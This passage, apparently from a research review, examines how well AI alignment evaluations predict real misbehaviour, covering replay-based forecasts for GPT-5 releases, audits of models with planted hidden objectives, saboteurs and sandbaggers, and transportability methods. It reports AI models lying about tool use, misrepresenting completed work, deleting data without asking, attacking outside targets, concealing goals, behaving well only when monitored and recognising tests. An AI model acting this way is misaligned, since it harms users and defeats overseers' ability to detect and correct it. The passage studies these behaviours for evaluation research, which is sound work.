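Both the simulation and the Challenging Prompts were used to forecast the direction of 27 changes, one for each of nine behaviours in each of three releases. The simulation gave the correct direction for 20 changes and the Challenging Prompts for 16. Among the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was correct for 12 and the Challenging Prompts for 7. The Challenging Prompts did slightly better on the 14 smaller changes, with 9 correct compared with 8 for the simulation.

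Extremism accounts for part of the gap between 12 and 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on this behaviour, where the test gave every model a perfect score and so forecast no change. Without extremism, the counts are 9 and 7 out of 10.

A developer also can't tell before release which changes will be large, so it has to rely on the size of the forecast change. In the rounded published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those. That record is useful, but some of the changes forecast to be large were small. For example, the simulation forecast that self-harm content would fall by more than a factor of five between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the real rate only fell from 5.5 to 5.0.

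### A correlation of 0.91 and no gain over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the GPT-5.4 forecasts were more accurate overall than assuming no change (*p* = 0.66), even though the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91.

These results are compatible because, as in the earlier table of three models, the correlation mostly reflects how much more common some behaviours are than others, and the previous model's rates also reflect that. Across 20 behaviours, GPT-5.4's real rates correlate at 0.88 with the simulated rates and at 0.87 with GPT-5.2's real rates, used as forecasts without any testing.

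Correlating the changes in rates, instead of the rates themselves, removes this advantage. The simulation's forecasts of the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 correlate with the real changes at only about 0.4. The correlation rises to about 0.7 if calculator hacking, where the forecast was far off, is left out. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the forecast and real changes are measured from the same starting rate, so any error in that rate shifts both in the same direction.

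The study's formal comparison scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, which gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation scored better than assuming no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but a few common ones dominated the average. It did very well on lying about tools, forecasting 198 per 100,000 when the rate went from 65 to 207. It did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the rate went from 268 to 322. The simulation's forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75, close to the 1.80 for assuming no change, so the choice of scoring rule doesn't seem to explain why the simulation didn't score better overall.

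Williams and colleagues offer two reasons for the lack of an overall gain. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation also seems to have a fairly constant bias. It put harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Such a bias outweighs a small change in the real rate but matters less when the change is large. Where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of 11 behaviours. For the other 9 behaviours, it was closer for 3.

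If the bias is constant, a developer can remove it by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates. For the nine behaviours in the table, this would have cut the simulation's median error on GPT-5.4 from 1.5 to about 1.25, better than assuming no change. But on GPT-5.2, the same adjustment would have given a median error of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for assuming no change. The bias evidently isn't constant enough for the adjustment to be reliable.

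### Forecasts revised after release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, which the main results are based on. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

The researchers found two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes. An error in the code had made the regression look worse than it was. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse too. Correcting these mistakes weakened the case for the simulation over both methods. The table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than the method it was compared with.

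| Version of the forecasts | Against assuming no change | Against the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, since they made the corrections after seeing the data. Only the March forecasts match the situation of a developer deciding whether to release a model, and those forecasts did not clearly beat either rival. The later improvements to the simulation may well be real, but confirming them would require a test on a new release, with the method fixed in advance.

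### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

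A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own conversations after its release. Suppose a behaviour's real rate is 30, and its simulated rate is 10 on the new model's conversations and 20 on the old model's. The simulated environment lowers the rate from 30 to 10, since the model and messages are the same as in real use. Using the older messages raises it from 10 to 20, so the two errors partly cancel and the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

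For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies through different software from the real product's, and they have since fixed this. This is fairly good news for carrying evidence forward, because the change of model and users caused less error than faults that engineers can repair. A developer can also look for such faults before release by simulating the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with the known rates.

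The messages may matter more than the single comparison suggests. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during these periods, so the weekly variation doesn't come from users alone. Even so, the rate measured for GPT-5.2 depends on which weeks the developer samples, and Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

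### New misbehaviour and step changes

The audit step is meant to find problems that are not on the list. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by running the audit on a simulation of that release. This is one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to them.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, but nobody has measured whether it does.

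All four models came from one developer, appeared within seven months and were used in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn about step changes in what models can do, which are a problem for this method because old conversations contain only the requests that people thought worth making to the old model. If a successor can run a company's accounts for a week and its predecessor could not, few of the old conversations will include that request, and a larger sample won't help much. The accuracy of the GPT-5 forecasts therefore supports using the method for similar upgrades, but does not show how well it would work on the releases that worry people most.

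### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the real rates of 19 behaviours.

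The forecasts were much less accurate than those from recent private data. They correlated with real rates at 0.65 on a log scale, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. In the main study, which used only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each behaviour, once by their real rates and once by their WildChat rates. The average rank correlation over 18 behaviours was 0.57. This is lower than 0.91 but more relevant to choosing between models, because it compares them within each behaviour. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00002), although the 18 rankings amount to fewer independent tests if several behaviours rise and fall together. Williams and colleagues reported a related result that gives a better idea of the practical value.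 When they used WildChat to forecast which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. The average error on these was about 37 times as large as on the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of that average, since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11. Larger errors on these behaviours still make sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long jobs with tools.

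Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error on concealed uncertainty. A grader can't tell whether a model is concealing uncertainty without some evidence that the model was uncertain.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll then compared models from different developers. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to grade whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. Petri instead uses synthetic conversations over many turns to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or subverting oversight. The two rankings still correlated at 0.973 and put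 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour, which also governs what models do when the stakes are high. If so, an inexpensive test on everyday prompts would be informative about rare and severe failures in a new model. Their more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. The two methods would then agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking would be much evidence of how prone a model is to severe misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right.

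Recalculating the Petri ranking from its most serious behaviours alone would support the cautious explanation if agreement with WildChat fell sharply. Treating 0.973 as a validity coefficient would be a mistake, because it measures agreement between two tests, not between a test and real use. Models also tended to improve over time on both measures, so a ranking by release date might agree fairly well with each of them, but it would be little help in comparing two models released in the same month.

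The comparison also calls for some caution because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model, and it may favour replies from other OpenAI models because they share policies and training. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Later forecasts

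OpenAI published more estimates of this kind for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which could have provided a second test. But by July, OpenAI said, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with what happened. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. A developer that keeps improving its method between releases may never build up a track record for any one version of it. Running the old version alongside the new one for a single release would avoid this.

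For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI adopted the check on the environment described above. It simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. It also based its forecasts on the difference between two simulations, so that shared biases would partly cancel. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content, and would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for the number of comparisons. With 20 behaviours, about two would pass that threshold even if nothing had changed.

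OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents, whose work depends on files and services that change as they act. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so another model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave that model the original record of the work, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge compared simulated runs with real ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

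These agents provide the closest thing to a later replication. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that, inside OpenAI, the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored the model's real work there, it saw increases of similar size. This is encouraging because the WildChat forecasts were weakest for agents. But some of the replayed work came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rest only on its predecessor's traffic.

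OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast an improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. On 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The replay may therefore have been easier for Astra to recognize as a test than the low rates for earlier models would suggest.

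The same card describes a kind of situation that a replay of everyday work mostly leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of the 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into an open-source project. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might act differently in a real one. But situations like this would be rare in a random sample of office coding tasks, however many tasks OpenAI replayed.

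## Checking an evaluation on models trained to misbehave

Severe misbehaviour is too rare in ordinary use to test an evaluation against, so researchers plant known faults in models and check whether the evaluation detects them. They call these altered models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

Psychologists call this design known-groups validation. If a questionnaire measures depression, people in treatment for depression should score higher on it than other people. The design needs no data from deployment, so a developer can use it before release. But the developer still has to decide whether detecting faults that researchers planted in one model is good evidence that the evaluation will detect faults that arise on their own in another.

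### What a hit rate measures

A whole evaluation, like a grader, has a sensitivity (or hit rate) and a specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of faulty models it flags, and specificity is the share of sound models it clears. A study needs sound models as well as faulty ones, because an evaluation that flagged every model would have a perfect hit rate.

The probability that a flagged model is faulty depends on how common the fault is, as well as on the audit's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is a saboteur, and its audit has caught 80% of planted saboteurs and cleared 90% of sound models. If the audit flags the new model, the chance rises to about 30%. If the audit clears it, the chance falls to about 1.2%. But if the audit would catch only 30% of saboteurs that arose in ordinary training, a clean result lowers the chance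 only to about 3.9%. Most of the reassurance therefore depends on assuming that the audit catches these saboteurs about as often as planted ones, which tests on planted saboteurs can't confirm.

A hit rate also depends on how different the two groups are. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) checked a multiple-choice test of misalignment on GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to pick what a misaligned model would choose. This confirms that the answers are recognisably misaligned, but these two cases are much easier to tell apart than a sound model and a model with a subtle fault.

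### From one hidden objective to 56 models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Because the exercise used only one model and one fault, it could not show whether detection depends on the base model (the model that researchers start from) or on how they train the fault into it. The same people also could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

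Anthropic then used AI agents as investigators. These agents can repeat an audit as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours. With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 35% to 93%.

AuditBench is a larger collection, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained in each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

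The agent's success depended heavily on how the target models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The best tool had the target model continue many varied pieces of raw text. On the easiest group, it raised success from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 86.6%. On the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had validated the best tool only on models trained with documents would have greatly overestimated how well it works on the hardest group.

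Hit rates also depended on the fault. Using chat alone, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs. With access to results from Petri, the auditing tool whose rankings Sheahan and Carroll compared with their own, it did so in 41. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare less often with the Petri results, in 37 runs compared with 60 using chat alone. An average hit rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluation would find a particular fault.

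The scoring was generous, since the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but wrong guesses were not penalised, so the success rate does not measure specificity. The main results also come from a single base model, from the Llama family. Sheshadri and colleagues built versions based on Qwen 3 14B and confirmed that these showed the planted behaviours, but they caution that the tools may work differently on models other than Llama.

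### Bloom, and a control that had the fault too

Bloom is a tool that generates an evaluation from a description of a behaviour. One AI model invents scenarios, another plays the user and simulates any software tools, and a third scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To validate the tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) made ten altered versions of Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7, each with a different quirk. They created the quirks with hidden instructions in the system prompt, not with training. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered, and repeated the comparison three times.

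Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks, all but self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect and the result shouldn't count as a miss. A known-groups study can go wrong in this way when the model assumed to be sound has the same fault as the altered one.

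The result also depended on which model ran the conversations. On a quirk that made the altered model increasingly peppy, the altered and unaltered models differed by only about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but by about six points when other models did. If a developer upgrades the model that runs its tests when it releases a successor, it can't assume that the old validation still applies, even if the test's instructions are the same.

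The study tested two target models from one company, and their quirks came from system prompts, not training. Because a system prompt states the quirk outright, the quirk may be more consistent and easier to find than one learned in training. The nine successes are good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour that is plainly present, but they don't show how it performs across training methods.

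### A blind test of a pre-release audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other models were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results.

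The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. Coin tosses would get all five right only about 3% of the time, so the audit evidently works to some degree. But three saboteurs are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely, since an audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20.

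Without the researcher, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but all five models showed a good deal of general misbehaviour, so these conversations made little difference to the averages and didn't appear in its summary reports. Like the saboteurs, the benign models had gone through extra training, and they behaved worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with that model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on the automated scores alone, but so would the benign models. If the released model had been the only control, the agent would have seemed to be detecting sabotage when it was partly detecting side effects of the extra training.

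A better control goes through the same kind of training without acquiring the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five faulty versions of Qwen3-8B with a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. Controls with harmless odd behaviours are also useful. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested ways to catch models that deliberately underperform, and harmless distracting behaviours caused false alarms in several detection methods.

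All five models in Anthropic's blind test derived from one version of Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs differed somewhat in training, and the automated agent caught only the one trained on the most blatant examples. The test therefore supports the claim that the agent can catch overt sabotage in models much like Sonnet 4.5, but gives little indication of how often it would catch saboteurs built from a new base model.

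### The same fault planted in different ways

The differences in AuditBench may arise because some training methods plant a stronger fault, which is easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to rule this out. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small base models using seven methods. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with tools that examine a model's internal activity.

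Detection still varied widely. The ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes from one base model to the other. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that researchers who have validated a technique on one base model need to test it on others before assuming it generalises.

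Two results suggest that the usual methods of training a quirk into a model make it too easy to detect. With those methods, an investigator using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 10.8% when researchers instead worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's training, and 16.3% when a fresh model picked it up by imitating one that already had it. These models have only about a billion parameters, and evaluations that look only at behaviour may be less sensitive to how the quirk was trained in. But AuditBench found large differences between training methods with ordinary conversation tools too.

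### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Critics of model organisms argue that these models differ from naturally misaligned ones in ways that affect detection. Researchers usually plant a fault through brief training on one subject, while developers train their models on a broad mixture. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn that brief, narrow training can make the planted subject unnaturally prominent, leave the rest of the model's behaviour poorly controlled and produce a fault that disappears when the context changes. When Slocum trained models to believe false facts, the models sometimes brought up those facts in barely related conversations. Colleagues found signs of the facts in the models' internal activity before anyone asked about them.

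Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They reported that mixing general text into the training data removed the traces, but this remedy did not work reliably for Szablewski and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four.

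Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule, and found that the models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's. After retraining with a gentler method, the rule tended to become easier to find with one common tool in the models that regained the most ability. In a separate set of 163 models with planted medical biases, those with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their chat quality. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a hit rate on damaged models could be too low as well as too high.

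Defenders of planted faults can argue that no other method lets evaluators know beforehand what an evaluation should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses them for this reason, noting that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown and that confounding factors are hard to control. Cloud and Slocum acknowledge that planted faults may be more realistic than they look, because developers' own later training is fairly narrow and a model that really was scheming might have its scheme in mind even during unrelated tasks.

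The defenders also argue that failing to find a planted fault is enough to show that an evaluation is invalid, however artificial the fault may be. This is mostly right, provided that the training actually produced the fault. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model trained to put users first that still claimed to serve a grader on 5% of questions and OpenAI's leadership on 7%. Because researchers know what fault they tried to plant, they can check for such problems by testing the model directly with prompts designed to bring it out.

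If an evaluation misses a fault that was trained into a model, this shows only that the evaluation doesn't always find such faults. The hardest AuditBench models were specially trained not to confess, and a fault that arose naturally might be easier to find. A developer with no better evaluation might reasonably keep one that fails on those models, but could not treat its failure to find a fault as strong evidence that a new model is safe.

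The critics' case is strongest against using the rate at which an evaluation detects planted faults to estimate how often it would detect natural ones. The estimate could be too high or too low, by an unknown amount. Passing is still some evidence that the evaluation works, especially if it detects faults planted by several training methods that leave different traces. An evaluation that relied on the side effects of one method would probably fail on some of the others.

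### Planting the fault in the successor's own base model

A developer can remove one part of the uncertainty by planting the same faults in the successor's base model. This is a local validation study that can be done before deployment. The developer should plant the faults in several ways, including demonstrations, descriptive documents and, if affordable, changes to the ordinary training data. Each method also needs a control with the same amount of training but no planted fault, and a direct check that the fault is about as strong in the new model as in the old one.

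If the hit rate drops from the old base model to the new one with every method of training models to misbehave, the evaluation probably works less well on the new model. If the hit rate is similar on both base models but varies greatly between methods, the change of model matters less than the uncertainty about how a fault would arise naturally.

Such a comparison needs many models with planted faults. A developer would need about 80 independent cases on each base model to distinguish a true hit rate of 80% on the old one from 60% on the new one with the usual statistical power. AuditBench's 56 models share only 14 behaviours, so they amount to fewer than 56 independent cases. Planting the same faults in both base models allows a paired comparison, which may reduce the number of cases needed.

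A training recipe that produces misbehaviour in one base model may also fail on another. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) produced a model that followed company policy mainly when monitored, without showing it examples of that behaviour. Their recipe worked fully on only one other base model, partly on a second and not at all on the Nemotron models. If a recipe doesn't produce the misbehaviour in the successor, the developer learns nothing about how often the evaluation would detect it in that model. The developer also can't conclude that the successor is immune, because a different recipe might have worked.

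Outside evaluators can rarely run these checks, since they would need to train the unreleased model themselves. Even a developer can train in only the faults it has thought of. If a new model's abilities allow a kind of sabotage that no earlier model could attempt, the fact that an evaluation detects most of the older faults is weak evidence that it would catch the new sabotage.

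## Comparing the new model with the models already studied

An evaluator who can't plant faults in a new model, or wait for data on its real use, can still compare it with the reference models and judge whether the evidence from them applies. Employers make a similar judgement when they use another firm's validity study. American regulators wrote rules for this in 1978, and later work on causal inference has clarified the assumptions it requires.

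### When an employer may borrow a study

Four US agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to deal with tests that select one racial, ethnic or sex group much less often than another. An employer that uses such a test needs evidence that it is valid, but may rely on a study done elsewhere under certain conditions. The study must clearly show that the test is valid, and job analyses must show that workers in the job studied and in the employer's own job perform "substantially the same major work behaviors". The study should also examine whether the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market.

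Even then, the employer cannot rely on the study if another variable in the study is likely to affect validity significantly. A test's name, its reputation and the number of firms that use it do not count as evidence of validity. The Guidelines tell employers to consider how the job and the labour market have changed since the study, but set no date after which a study expires.

These rules are losing their official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations, though it still requires federal employers to base selection on sound job analysis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*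 (2026) reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The legal objection is to holding employers liable for unequal outcomes they may not have intended, which is no reason to doubt that an employer should compare two jobs before applying a study of one to the other.

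An AI developer can do the equivalent of job analysis by describing the work that the successor and the reference models do. But the fairness condition may be the closer parallel, because a successor is a new kind of test-taker as well as being used for new work. Even among people in similar jobs, a test's validity can depend on who takes it. The General Aptitude Test Battery, for example, was less valid for Black workers than for white workers.

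### Building an estimate from the parts of a job

Sometimes no earlier study covers a similar enough job. Psychologists can then use synthetic validity, which estimates a test's validity for a whole job from its validity for the job's components. They divide many jobs into components, such as entering data or dealing with customers, and estimate how well the test predicts performance on each. For a new job with two components, they combine the estimates as follows:

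validity for the job = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*c*)

Here *w* is the weight of a component in overall performance, *r* is the test's validity for that component, and *c* is the correlation between performance on the two components, with both measured on a common scale. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40 for data entry and 0.10 for dealing with customers, and *c* is 0.30. If the two components have equal weight, the estimated validity for the job is 0.31. If dealing with customers has three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is 0.20.

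A developer could do the same with components such as answering questions, editing code and using a web browser, and so use evidence from reference models whose work only partly overlaps with the successor's. The method assumes that the test predicts behaviour on a component equally well whatever else the job involves, which is doubtful for AI agents. A model might handle email safely and make payments safely, yet behave badly when it does both, because an email can contain instructions to send money. The method also cannot be used for a component that no reference model performed.

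### Reweighting old evidence for a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers may carry a causal effect from one population to another. They call this transportability. Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients under 50 and 30% of older ones, and four-fifths of the patients in a trial were under 50. The cure rate in the trial would be 54%. In a city where only two-fifths of patients are under 50, we should expect 42%. The general formula is

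*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ*z* *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

where *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that somebody deliberately gives the treatment *x*, and *z* is the characteristic on which the populations differ. The asterisk marks the new population. The formula takes the results for each age group from the trial and the size of each age group from the city.

Researchers draw their assumptions as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A simple diagram for an alignment evaluation would have arrows from a model's tendency to cheat to both its test score and its cheating in real use, and an arrow from the length of its tasks to its cheating in real use. A node labelled S stands for whatever differs between the reference models and the successor. As *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* explains, an arrow from S to a variable means the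 variable differs between the populations, and no arrow means it does not. If users give the successor longer tasks, the diagram has an arrow from S to task length.

If S has no other arrow to anything that affects cheating, the developer can reweight. It averages the rates at which reference models with similar scores cheated on short and long tasks, weighted by the proportions of short and long tasks expected for the successor. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives the general rule that reweighting works if the measured characteristics block every path from S to the outcome. The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* gives an example for predictions, in which a heart disease risk formula based on smoking and statin use carries over if people with the same smoking and statin history have the same risk in both populations.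 The developer likewise has to assume that a reference model and a successor with the same score would cheat equally often on tasks of the same length. If the successor would cheat more, the diagram needs an arrow directly from S to cheating, and reweighting by task length can't correct for the difference.

In *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to medicines. They recommend checking that a transfer is feasible before attempting it. Researchers must have measured everything that both changes the treatment's effect and differs between the populations, and the old data must include every relevant subgroup in the new population. They also describe methods that need detailed data from the old population but only summary figures from the new one. These methods could suit an outside evaluator who can see a developer's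 usage statistics but not its users' conversations.

The requirement for overlap is hard to meet when a new model can do new things. Suppose 70% of a successor's tasks resemble earlier ones, and the developer forecasts that the model will cheat on 2% of those. Those tasks would then add 1.4 percentage points to the overall cheating rate. The other 30% of tasks could add from 0 to 30 points, and reweighting old data can't narrow that range. The developer also has to guess the 70% figure, since it can't observe how people will use the model before they have it.

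Measuring a difference isn't enough either, because the right correction depends on its cause. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a diagram of two populations that have the same ages but differ in how age relates to some measured characteristic. If age affects the outcome and the characteristic doesn't, reweighting by the characteristic would introduce an error. The same could happen with AI models. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, models cheat on 5% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, and hard tasks used to produce long conversations while easy ones produced short ones. The developer then changes the interface so that it splits every long conversation into short ones. If the developer reweighted the old results by conversation length, they would forecast a cheating rate of 1%, but the rate would still be 3% because the tasks had not changed.

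### Whether the same score means the same thing

The diagram also has no arrow from S to the test score. This represents another assumption, called measurement invariance in psychology, that people with the same level of a trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test made of long word problems violates this assumption if some pupils are reading in their second language, because they will score lower than equally good mathematicians reading in their first.

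In the simplest case, psychologists write

score = *a* + *b* × trait + random error

and check whether *a* and *b* are the same in both groups. If only *a* differs, the test still shows who has more of the trait within each group, but comparisons between the groups are biased. If *b* differs too, even a difference of five points means different things in the two groups.

Alignment evaluations that count only successful misbehaviour, as AgentHarm does, can violate invariance. Suppose an old model and a new one each attempt harm in 20% of scenarios. If the old model succeeds in 50% of its attempts and the new one in 90%, their scores are 10% and 18%. A developer might wrongly conclude that the new model is more willing to do harm, when it is only more competent. The scores may still be right for estimating how much damage each model would do.

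Psychologists test invariance with large samples from each group, but a developer has only one successor. The developer can still compare the models scenario by scenario and look for a type of scenario on which the successor does much better or worse than its other results suggest. This comparison would not reveal a change that lowered every score equally, because that would look the same as a real improvement. To detect it, the developer needs measurements that the suspected change can't affect. For example, if the concern is that a grader finds the successor's explanations more persuasive, file logs can show whether the model deleted a file, whatever it wrote afterwards.

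### What to compare

The developer should ask how each difference between the successor and the reference models could change the relation between score and behaviour. Five kinds of difference seem most likely to matter.

Greater capability can turn failed attempts at misbehaviour into successful ones, as in the last example. It can also make a test too easy, so that every new model gets a perfect score and the test no longer distinguishes between them. A more capable model may also be better at recognising that it is being tested.

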